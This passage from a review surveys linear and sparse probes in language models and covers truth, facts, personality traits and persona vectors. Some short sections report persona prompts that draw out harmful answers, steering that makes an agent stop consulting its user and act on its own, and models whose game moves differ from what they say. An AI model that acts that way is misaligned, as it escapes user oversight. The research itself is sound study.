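# Linear probes for facts, traits and truth in language models

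## What is a linear probe, and what does a successful one show?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out whether that activity carries information about some property of the input. The property may be grammatical (whether a word is a verb), factual (whether a city is in Europe) or harder to define (whether a statement is true). Training the probe does not change the network. The probe takes the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. It succeeds when the total is above the threshold for texts with the property and below it for texts without the property, including texts it was not trained on.

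Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to image-recognition networks at many depths. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers, which take a reading without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe at the input misclassified 99% of unseen images. Across sixteen further probes, the error fell at every step but one, reaching 31% at the last.

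That seems odd at first, because a layer can only keep or lose the information about the picture that the previous layer passed on. Alain and Bengio explain that the information can still become easier to use. They print a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape. A linear probe detects information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. This restriction is especially relevant to language models because their layers also begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so a later layer could read whatever a linear probe can. A successful probe does not show that any later layer does so.

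### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and then predicts the next token. An activation is the list that the model computes for a given token at a given layer. Llama-3.2-3B, the small model that *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines for gender-associated bias, has 28 layers, and each activation is 3,072 numbers long.

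Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in the way most probing work now assumes. Each token has a residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and then adds its output to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. A neuron here means one coordinate of the MLP's internal activations after a nonlinear function has been applied. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

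The residual stream and the neurons need different kinds of probe. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate to mean something by itself. A probe on the stream therefore combines all the coordinates. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to mean something by itself. Sparse probes take advantage of this and are limited to a few neurons.

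### Building a probe

A linear probe is trained on labelled texts, and poorly chosen texts can make it detect the wrong property. To train a probe for truth, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote one true and one false statement of the form "The city of Baghdad is in China" for each of several hundred cities. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise the country name alone would have given some information about the label. The negative examples affect what the probe measures as much as the positive ones do. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that a probe for "is a politician" trained to separate politicians' names from random words may well detect "is a person" instead, because few random words name people.

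The researcher next chooses which layer and token to take activations from. Many researchers use the last token of the prompt because, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, attention has by then had access to every earlier token, and the model produces its answer from that position. Marks and Tegmark instead searched for the best place by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, one position at a time, and looking for the positions where the copy pushed the model's verdict towards "true". In LLaMA-2-13B, this led them to layer 15 and the punctuation mark that closes the sentence. At the last word, just before the punctuation mark, the activations sometimes varied more with the word itself than with the truth of the statement. A third option is to average activations over all the tokens of a passage, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for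 French text then cannot tell a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs.

The researcher then runs the model over every text, stores the chosen activations and fits the weights on part of them. The rest must stay out of the fitting. *It's How You Ask* had 2,068 texts and split them into five parts, so that each probe trained on about 1,650 texts and faced the remaining fifth. With 3,072 weights and 1,650 examples a linear classifier can almost always reproduce any labels whatever, random ones included, so a perfect score on the training texts is worthless. On held-out texts the probes identified a text's dialect with 98.8% accuracy at the best layer, and the gender of the name in its sign-off with 71.7%. (A best layer picked out of 29 readings, the input embedding among them, flatters the result a little, though hardly enough to matter for the first of those figures.)

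A probe's accuracy depends on where its threshold is set, so much of the literature reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank positives below negatives. If all the scores rise by the same amount on a new batch of texts, a probe that ranks perfectly may classify every text as positive. Its accuracy on a balanced set would then be 50%, while its AUROC would still be 1. Anyone who wants to use a probe to flag texts rather than rank them therefore still has to find a threshold that works, even if the AUROC is high.

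### Three ways to get the direction

Every linear probe computes a score w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of activations, and researchers call it the probe's direction. Three methods of computing w are common.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability through the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means needs no fitting. It is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples, w = μ₊ − μ₋. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the threshold at the midpoint between the two means' scores. The covariance-adjusted discriminant,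 which goes back to R. A. Fisher in 1936, corrects the difference of means for noise with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The covariance matrix Σ records how widely each coordinate varies around its class mean and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives noisy coordinates less weight relative to the others.

The mean difference and the discriminant can point in quite different directions. In an invented two-dimensional example, the positive mean exceeds the negative mean by 2 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second, so the mean difference is (2, 1). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. The discriminant divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4), about 56 degrees away from the mean difference.

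Along the mean difference, the two classes lie 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 apart, and the variance of the scores is 2²·4 + 1²·0.25 = 16.25, a standard deviation of about 4.03. Along the discriminant, the classes also lie 0.5·2 + 4·1 = 5 apart, but the variance is only 0.5²·4 + 4²·0.25 = 5, a standard deviation of about 2.24. If the data are normal with equal covariance in both classes, the AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC is therefore about 0.81 along the mean difference and 0.94 along the discriminant. The mean difference gives more weight to the first coordinate because the gap is wider there, but that coordinate is mostly noise. The second coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.92.

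Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression and the linear discriminant give the same direction when the data are normally distributed with equal covariance and the number of examples grows without limit. Real activations meet none of these conditions exactly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression learns from all the training activations, so it can separate classes even when the difference between their means separates them badly.

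One practical reason to use the plain difference is that the discriminant needs the inverse of a covariance matrix. For 3,072 dimensions, that matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries. A couple of thousand texts are too few to estimate them reliably, and the raw estimate has no inverse. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which uses the discriminant to tell a model's text from human text, has to stabilise the estimate with a standard correction (Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage).

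The other reason is that the noise may change. In the invented example, suppose the variance of the second coordinate rises from 0.25 to 4 in a new set of texts while the means stay the same. The old discriminant, which relied almost entirely on that coordinate having low variance, falls from 0.94 to 0.67. The mean difference falls only from 0.81 to 0.79 and is now the better probe. Marks and Tegmark follow the same logic and apply the covariance correction only when they test on the kind of data they trained on. They also argue that if a model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. The tilted direction classifies better but is a less accurate description of how the model stores truth. The mean difference stays on the truth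 direction if the other feature is unrelated to truth in the training texts, which is a strong assumption.

### When the probe learns the task by itself

A more powerful classifier, such as a small neural network, could detect properties that no weighted sum can, but often there are none to detect. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares logistic regression with a network of 256 hidden units at detecting hallucinations (fluent statements that a model makes up) across three language models and three datasets. The two classifiers' scores differ by at most 0.002 for each of the nine pairs of model and dataset, and both average 0.952.

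A strong enough probe can also learn the task from the labels while using little information from the model under study. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. These tags had no connection to English grammar, so a probe could do well only by memorising which word goes with which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's 0.1-point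 advantage on the real task is therefore almost no evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and a tagger can label most words correctly from their identity alone.

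In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object to this test because a control task is nothing like language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorise the tags. On their view, as Belinkov reports it, a researcher who wants to know how much information the activations contain should use the most powerful probe available. That seems right for that question, but such a probe is the wrong tool for finding out what is easy to extract, which is what Alain and Bengio wanted to know. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more awkward problem for the test. Its method, which extracts the property with a prompt instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.5% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests in the same work suggested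 the opposite. Activations encode the identity of the word, which alone determines its control label, so the test relies on a mistaken assumption that they hold no information about random labels.

Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences, which matters for truth because it is a property of statements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the check against a probe's own capacity. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) observes that capacity is hardly a concern for a difference of means taken from one dataset and applied to another, since nothing is fitted to the test data. It compares its directions with random ones and with ones computed from shuffled labels.

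Simpler baselines also help in judging a probe's accuracy. A named-entity tagger (for people, places and organisations) that gives every word its most common label can be right 86% of the time, so a probe's 93.5% is less impressive than it sounds. Untrained networks provide another baseline. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues measure what the activations add when the probe already has the baseline, such as the word's identity, rather than just comparing two scores. A low score may mean that the property is absent, or that it is at another layer or token, or in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

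### Present is not the same as used

Even when the controls come out well and a model does encode a property, the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Their probes, which were small and nonlinear, still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. With random embeddings, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

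Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, to test whether its predictions depended on them. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations of its last layer. With unedited activations, it got about 94% right when the word itself was visible in the input.

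| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

A probe can easily read where phrases start from BERT's last layer, yet removing that information does not hurt word prediction at all. Removing part of speech does hurt it, although the result in the last row is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 585 directions, and removing that many at random also does heavy damage. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the harm from removal. Six properties are too few for a strong test of correlation, and they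 grant that BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer and then carried them along. But the phrase-start result is enough to show that a probe's success does not establish that the model relies on what the probe reads.

Recent work finds the same gap in newer models, sometimes within a single answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials in which the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on nested brackets, a task whose correct solution is known. Probes could read three quantities from these models: the depth of nesting, a distance, and which open bracket has to close next. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, but cutting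 attention to the bracket that had to close next wrecked performance.

A probe can also rely partly on features the model uses and partly on features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks up the direction of a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few units from a large learned dictionary. Deleting the units that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Deleting the same number of units that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and deleting random units flipped it in 1%. The probe's weights did not reliably distinguish the units that mattered to both from those that mattered only to the probe.

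### Three questions to put to any probe

Testing a probe on held-out texts of the same kind as its training texts can determine whether the property is present in the activations, given a sensible baseline and a control. The probe's score on these texts measures separability.

Testing whether a probe transfers requires texts that differ from its training data in topic, wording or purpose. If a researcher holds back a random fifth of a dataset for testing, that fifth has the same quirks as the rest, so a probe that has learned a quirk can still get a perfect score.

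To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to intervene on the model while it runs. They can erase the probe's direction or add more of it (called steering), and then see whether the output changes. The probe's score can't show this, whatever texts it is tested on.

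## Which facts and personality traits have probes found in activations?

Linear probes have been most convincing on facts about named things, because researchers can check the results against known answers and test the probe on names from regions or periods that were missing from its training data. Personality traits have no known answers to check against, so it is often unclear what a trait probe detects.

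### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six datasets of about 20,000 to 40,000 entries each. Three held the names of places with their latitude and longitude. The other three held historical figures with their year of death, creative works with their release date, and New York Times headlines with their publication date. The researchers ran each entry through the Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at its last token. Their probe was a ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. It chooses the weights W that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where each row of A is the activation for one entry, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised.

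The table shows results for the largest model, Llama-2-70B. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The error is the share of names that the probe places closer to the correct point than the name that belongs there. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| Names | R² | Held-out block | Error, block in training | Error, block held out |
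|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

A small neural network hardly improved on the linear probe, raising R² by at most 0.015 and lowering it on three of the six datasets. Asking the model for the location or date in the prompt also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected.

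Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries to check that the probe wasn't just learning the map from its labels. If the model only had separate features for "in France", "in Japan" and so on, a probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude, add the results, and put every place at the centre of its country. It could not locate a country missing from its labels. The probes did worse on held-out countries but much better than chance, and tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents position, since features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result. Holding out a century barely hurt performance, though the probe could interpolate most centuries from those on either side.

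A probe can also predict the year well even if the model doesn't arrange years along a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses the release dates and US places with Llama-2-7B and fits several smooth functions of the year or position. Together, these functions trace a curve or a surface in the activations.

To test whether Llama-2-7B uses dates, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron that tracks release dates (correlation 0.77) at different values. They did this while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the neuron's value changed the decade the model predicted for all three. This is good evidence that the neuron affects the output, but they did not test the probe's direction this way.

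### Familiar names and answerable questions

A prompt can also contain a name that was absent from the model's training text, so there is no fact for a probe to find. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, asked whether activations differ for such names. They used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and facts such as the birthplace of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. Another language model invented similar-sounding names to replace the real ones. In the samples they checked, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name occurred at most twice.

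A logistic regression on activations at the last token of the name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best in layers just before the middle. A language model wrote the invented names, so they may have a recognisable style that the probe detects. Testing the probe on real people missing from the training text would settle this, but the benchmark includes no such people.

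Despite this signal, the models named specific birthplaces for people who don't exist. When Srinivas and colleagues compared prewritten endings, the larger models also assigned a higher probability to a specific wrong place than to a correct but vague phrase such as "a region in his country". Pythia models have only learned to continue text, and most text about a person's birthplace names a specific place, so these results are weak evidence about models that developers have trained to admit ignorance.

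In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from the question alone whether a model's answer would be right. They recorded the activation at the question's last token, before the model had written anything, and computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations for questions it went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. They did this for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia questions to find the direction and questions on other subjects to test it.

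The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people, and 0.59 to 0.77 on Olympic medals. The direction was nearly useless on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, where the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.60.

A probe could detect how hard a question is from its wording, without any information about what the model has learned. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore trained a second predictor on text embeddings of the questions from a separate system. This predictor did better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but worse on cities and birth years for all six. The probe thus captures information that carries over to new subjects better than question difficulty does. For simple sums, though, the 70B model's stated confidence scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

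Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions scored even lower on the direction than questions the models got wrong, which suggests that the direction tracks something like confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite Ferrando and others (2025), who found that directions for whether a model knows an entity affect whether the model refuses to answer. That finding adds some causal evidence, although it concerns different directions in different models.

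### Big Five scores from fictional characters

The Big Five is a standard scheme in psychology that scores people on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for a direction for each of these traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They needed texts labeled with trait scores, and surveying hundreds of people would have been expensive, so they had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Elizabeth Bennet. For each item, such as "I feel little concern for others", the model chose one of five levels of agreement and added a short explanation. The ten answers on each trait gave the character's score, and the explanations served as a description of the character. The descriptions leave out the characters' names, but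 GPT-5 identified Tony Soprano from his description on its first guess.

Frising and Balcells then put each description in the prompt, told the model to respond consistently with it, and gave it ten ordinary tasks, such as describing a difficult decision or listing the primary colours. They recorded the activations at every layer in three ways: at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the prompt, and averaged over the answer. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted score = w·a + b by least squares, where a is the averaged activation.

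Ten items with five levels each allow only 41 different totals, so each task provides at most 41 averages for fitting 8,192 weights. A perfect fit to so few averages would not be evidence of success, so the probe can only be judged by its performance on new material.

For this test, Frising and Balcells used adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. They prompted the model to answer in keeping with an adjective and projected the activation at the last token onto the trait's direction. The high and low adjectives separated cleanly for all five traits, best in the middle to late layers. The directions for different traits overlapped little. That may not hold generally, because *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Bhandari and others that found that Big Five steering directions are geometrically dependent on one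 another.

Steering worked under fewer conditions. Frising and Balcells added α times a trait's direction to the activations at the end of the prompt, in every layer. Values of α beyond ±0.4 turned the output into gibberish. In a forced-choice task, the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them typical of extraverts ("I make friends easily") and half of introverts ("I have little to say"). With the direction fitted to prompt averages, raising α moved its choices steadily from introverted to extraverted. The direction fitted to the last token had separated the adjectives very well but never got past a split of about 60 to 40, so a direction that detects a trait well can still be poor for changing it.

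When the system prompt described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements at every value of α, even with the better direction. Frising and Balcells also read steered open-ended answers and saw little change, but they had no numerical measure and say that personality may be hard to see in a reply to an unhappy customer. The forced-choice result is also limited, because it covers only extraversion and five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that produced the directions.

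*PERSONA* (2026) suggests that steering does not always have a weak effect on open-ended text. Steering toward the high and low poles of all five traits steadily raised the trait scores that three judge models gave to free-text answers. Traits that the model's training already encouraged had little room to increase, and traits that conflict with safety training were hard to steer. The judges' scores agreed, but language models may share the same stereotypes of how an extravert writes.

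### Persona vectors and the default assistant

*PERSONA* builds on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), a tendency to hallucinate, and "evil". A persona vector is another difference of means. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for Big Five traits that compares activations on the same inputs under a prompt that calls for the trait and a prompt that calls for its opposite. According to Frising and Balcells, Chen and colleagues also used a language model to judge how strongly a response expressed the trait.

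Persona vectors are produced from prompts, but according to *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), they can be used to monitor and control shifts in a model's traits during training and deployment. This is useful because training can change a model's character in ways its developers did not intend.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt. This produced 1,200 answers per role in each of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model discarded answers that did not express the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, then computed the principal components of these vectors, the directions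 along which the roles differ most.

The first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in almost the same order along it in all three models. When the models answered the same questions without a role, their average activation lay close to the professional end of this component and nearer the middle of the other components. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as this default average minus the average of the roles that the models fully played.

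Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to fully adopt a role. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the assistant end made the models resist prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers.

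Lu and colleagues also tracked models' positions on the axis during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position.

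Models were also more likely to answer a harmful question in a second exchange when the first had left them far from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. However, the demon character gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant. The axis measures distance from the default character but gives little information about which character has replaced it.

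As a remedy, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, τ, for the projection onto the axis v. They replaced each activation h with h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0), which raises the projection to τ if it is lower and otherwise leaves h unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, applying this to a block of middle-to-late layers cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. They chose the layers and τ using these same kinds of test, so the reduction may be somewhat overstated.

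### Five traits and one change in behaviour

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found that a developer could not adjust five traits of AI agents separately, although the near-independence of the Big Five directions might suggest otherwise. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. He wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out or suppress each trait in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, trained linear probes on sparse autoencoder units, and translated the probes' weights back into directions in the residual stream. He then steered the model through 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help.

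Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. Steering for autonomy cut these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. All five trait directions made the model ask less, and Yap concludes that they mainly shift a single tendency to act rather than defer. However, steering for autonomy led to a lot of code execution, while steering for tool use led almost entirely to web searches.

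The evidence for one axis is weaker than Yap's title suggests. He measures autonomy by whether the model avoids asking the user and deference by whether it asks, so one must fall when the other rises. A model that does nothing also counts as fully autonomous. This affects the results for persistence and risk calibration, whose directions had the largest effects on the autonomy measure but mostly made the model stop calling tools, with no clear increase in other actions. The evidence is stronger for autonomy, tool use and deference, whose directions did make the model act more.

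The five directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the common axis is in the model's behaviour and not in its activations. However, an angle means little between directions from different layers, and only one of the ten pairs, tool use and risk calibration, comes from the same layer. Those two probes were almost equally accurate, with R² of 0.792 and 0.795, but the tool-use direction increased tool use while the risk direction only suppressed activity, so their accuracy did not predict which one would steer the model.

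### Description, role or disposition

A trait probe may detect a trait that a text describes, a role that the model is playing, or a lasting disposition of the model. If a user pastes in a boastful letter and asks for a neutral summary, a probe for boastfulness in the text should score high, and a probe for boastfulness in the model's current role should score low. A probe for a lasting disposition should give the same score with or without the letter.

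Frising and Balcells cannot tell whether their probes detect the description in the prompt or the role the model adopts, because the model was always instructed to act on the description. The prompt averages include the description's tokens, so a probe on them could succeed by detecting mentions of parties. The adjective test doesn't resolve this, because the adjectives were in the prompt too. The probes also could not have learned to detect a disposition, because every activation came from one model with the same weights. Yap took activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done anything, so his probes may also have detected the wording of the instructions. His agent runs test the effects of steering, so they don't show that an unsteered model with a high score is more autonomous.

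The judge in Lu and colleagues' experiment matters here because it kept only answers in which the model had taken on the role. Their comparison with the default also separates playing a role from not playing one. But a position on the axis that changes with the user's last message is a temporary state. If any position reflects a disposition, it is the model's starting position when nobody has asked it to play a role.

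A trait direction is not evidence that a model is disposed to show that trait, either. A model needs to represent cruelty to predict novels and forum posts, whether or not it is disposed to be cruel. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical role components in the base version of Gemma, before its developers trained it to be an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also follows persona vectors through pretraining checkpoints.

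To show a disposition, researchers would have to hold the prompts fixed and vary the model. They could give the same neutral prompts to two versions of a model that differ only in their fine-tuning, then check whether the version with the higher projection shows more of the trait across many unrelated tasks. Using persona vectors to monitor training comes closest to this. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also helps by separating the traits that two open-weight models show by default from those that appear only under steering.

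The tasks would have to include actions as well as answers to questions. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered models for traits such as altruism and forgiveness in strategic games, and found that what the models said could differ from how they played. A judge who read only a model's descriptions of itself could credit it with a trait that its moves did not show.

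## How does sparse probing pick out single neurons?

A probe with thousands of weights can detect a fact or a trait without revealing much about where in the layer the information lies. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights, so it uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, for example, it must distinguish French text from other text using the value of a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for over 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property and layer, they labelled a set of texts, searched for the k neurons that best separated the two classes, fitted a probe to those neurons alone and scored it on held-out texts. They then looked at what else made the most interesting neurons fire.

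### Why MLP neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for meaningful coordinates inside the MLPs because the residual stream can be rotated without changing a model's behaviour, while the MLP nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. In Pythia models this nonlinearity is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a neuron's input and an unrelated feature subtracts 2. The neuron then outputs 0 both when a text has both features and when it has neither, so its output can't be used to distinguish the two cases later in the model. A model therefore does better if its important features have their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues probed the activations after the GELU because the next matrix computes weighted sums of those values, as a linear probe does.

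In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model in which 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. A model they trained with a random rotation between the stream and the layers performed just as well, and its stream had no such coordinates. They suspect the cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that no coordinates stood out in a small model trained with a simpler algorithm. The extreme values therefore seem to be a by-product of training, and they aren't a good reason to look for one feature per coordinate in the stream.

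The evidence for neurons agrees better with the theory. Gurnee and colleagues probed the early layers of Pythia-1B for compound words such as "social security", once using single neurons and once using random combinations of them. The best 50 neurons in a layer scored higher than the best 50 random combinations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, which is only a linear transformation of the same neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity.

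Llama and many other recent models use gated MLPs, where a neuron's value is a product of two numbers, σ(g)·u, and can be strongly negative or strongly positive. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each such neuron as two features, one for each sign.

### Searching for the best subset

A k-sparse probe minimises the training loss Σ ℓ(yᵢ, w·aᵢ + b) under the condition ‖w‖₀ ≤ k. Here aᵢ holds the neuron values for example i, yᵢ is its label, and ‖w‖₀ counts the nonzero weights. Fitting the weights is easy once the neurons are chosen, but choosing the neurons is hard. Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons in each layer, which gives about 7.3 × 10¹¹ possible sets of three and 1.3 × 10²⁹ sets of eight. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

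The usual shortcut is to score the neurons and keep the k with the highest scores. The simplest score is the absolute difference between a neuron's mean values on positive and negative examples. This favours neurons with large values, even if they are unreliable. The F-statistic corrects for that by comparing the variation between the classes with the variation within them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which applies the mean-difference method to the units of learned dictionaries, instead divides each unit's value by its typical size when active. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It also gives a high score to a neuron that is very high or very low on French text and moderate elsewhere, although a linear probe on that neuron alone can't use that pattern.

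Choosing the neurons with the highest individual scores can produce a poor set. Suppose neuron A fires on 60 of 100 French tokens, neuron B on 58 of the same 60, and neuron C on the other 40, and none fires on any other token. A and B have the highest individual scores but together detect only 60 French tokens, while A and C detect all 100.

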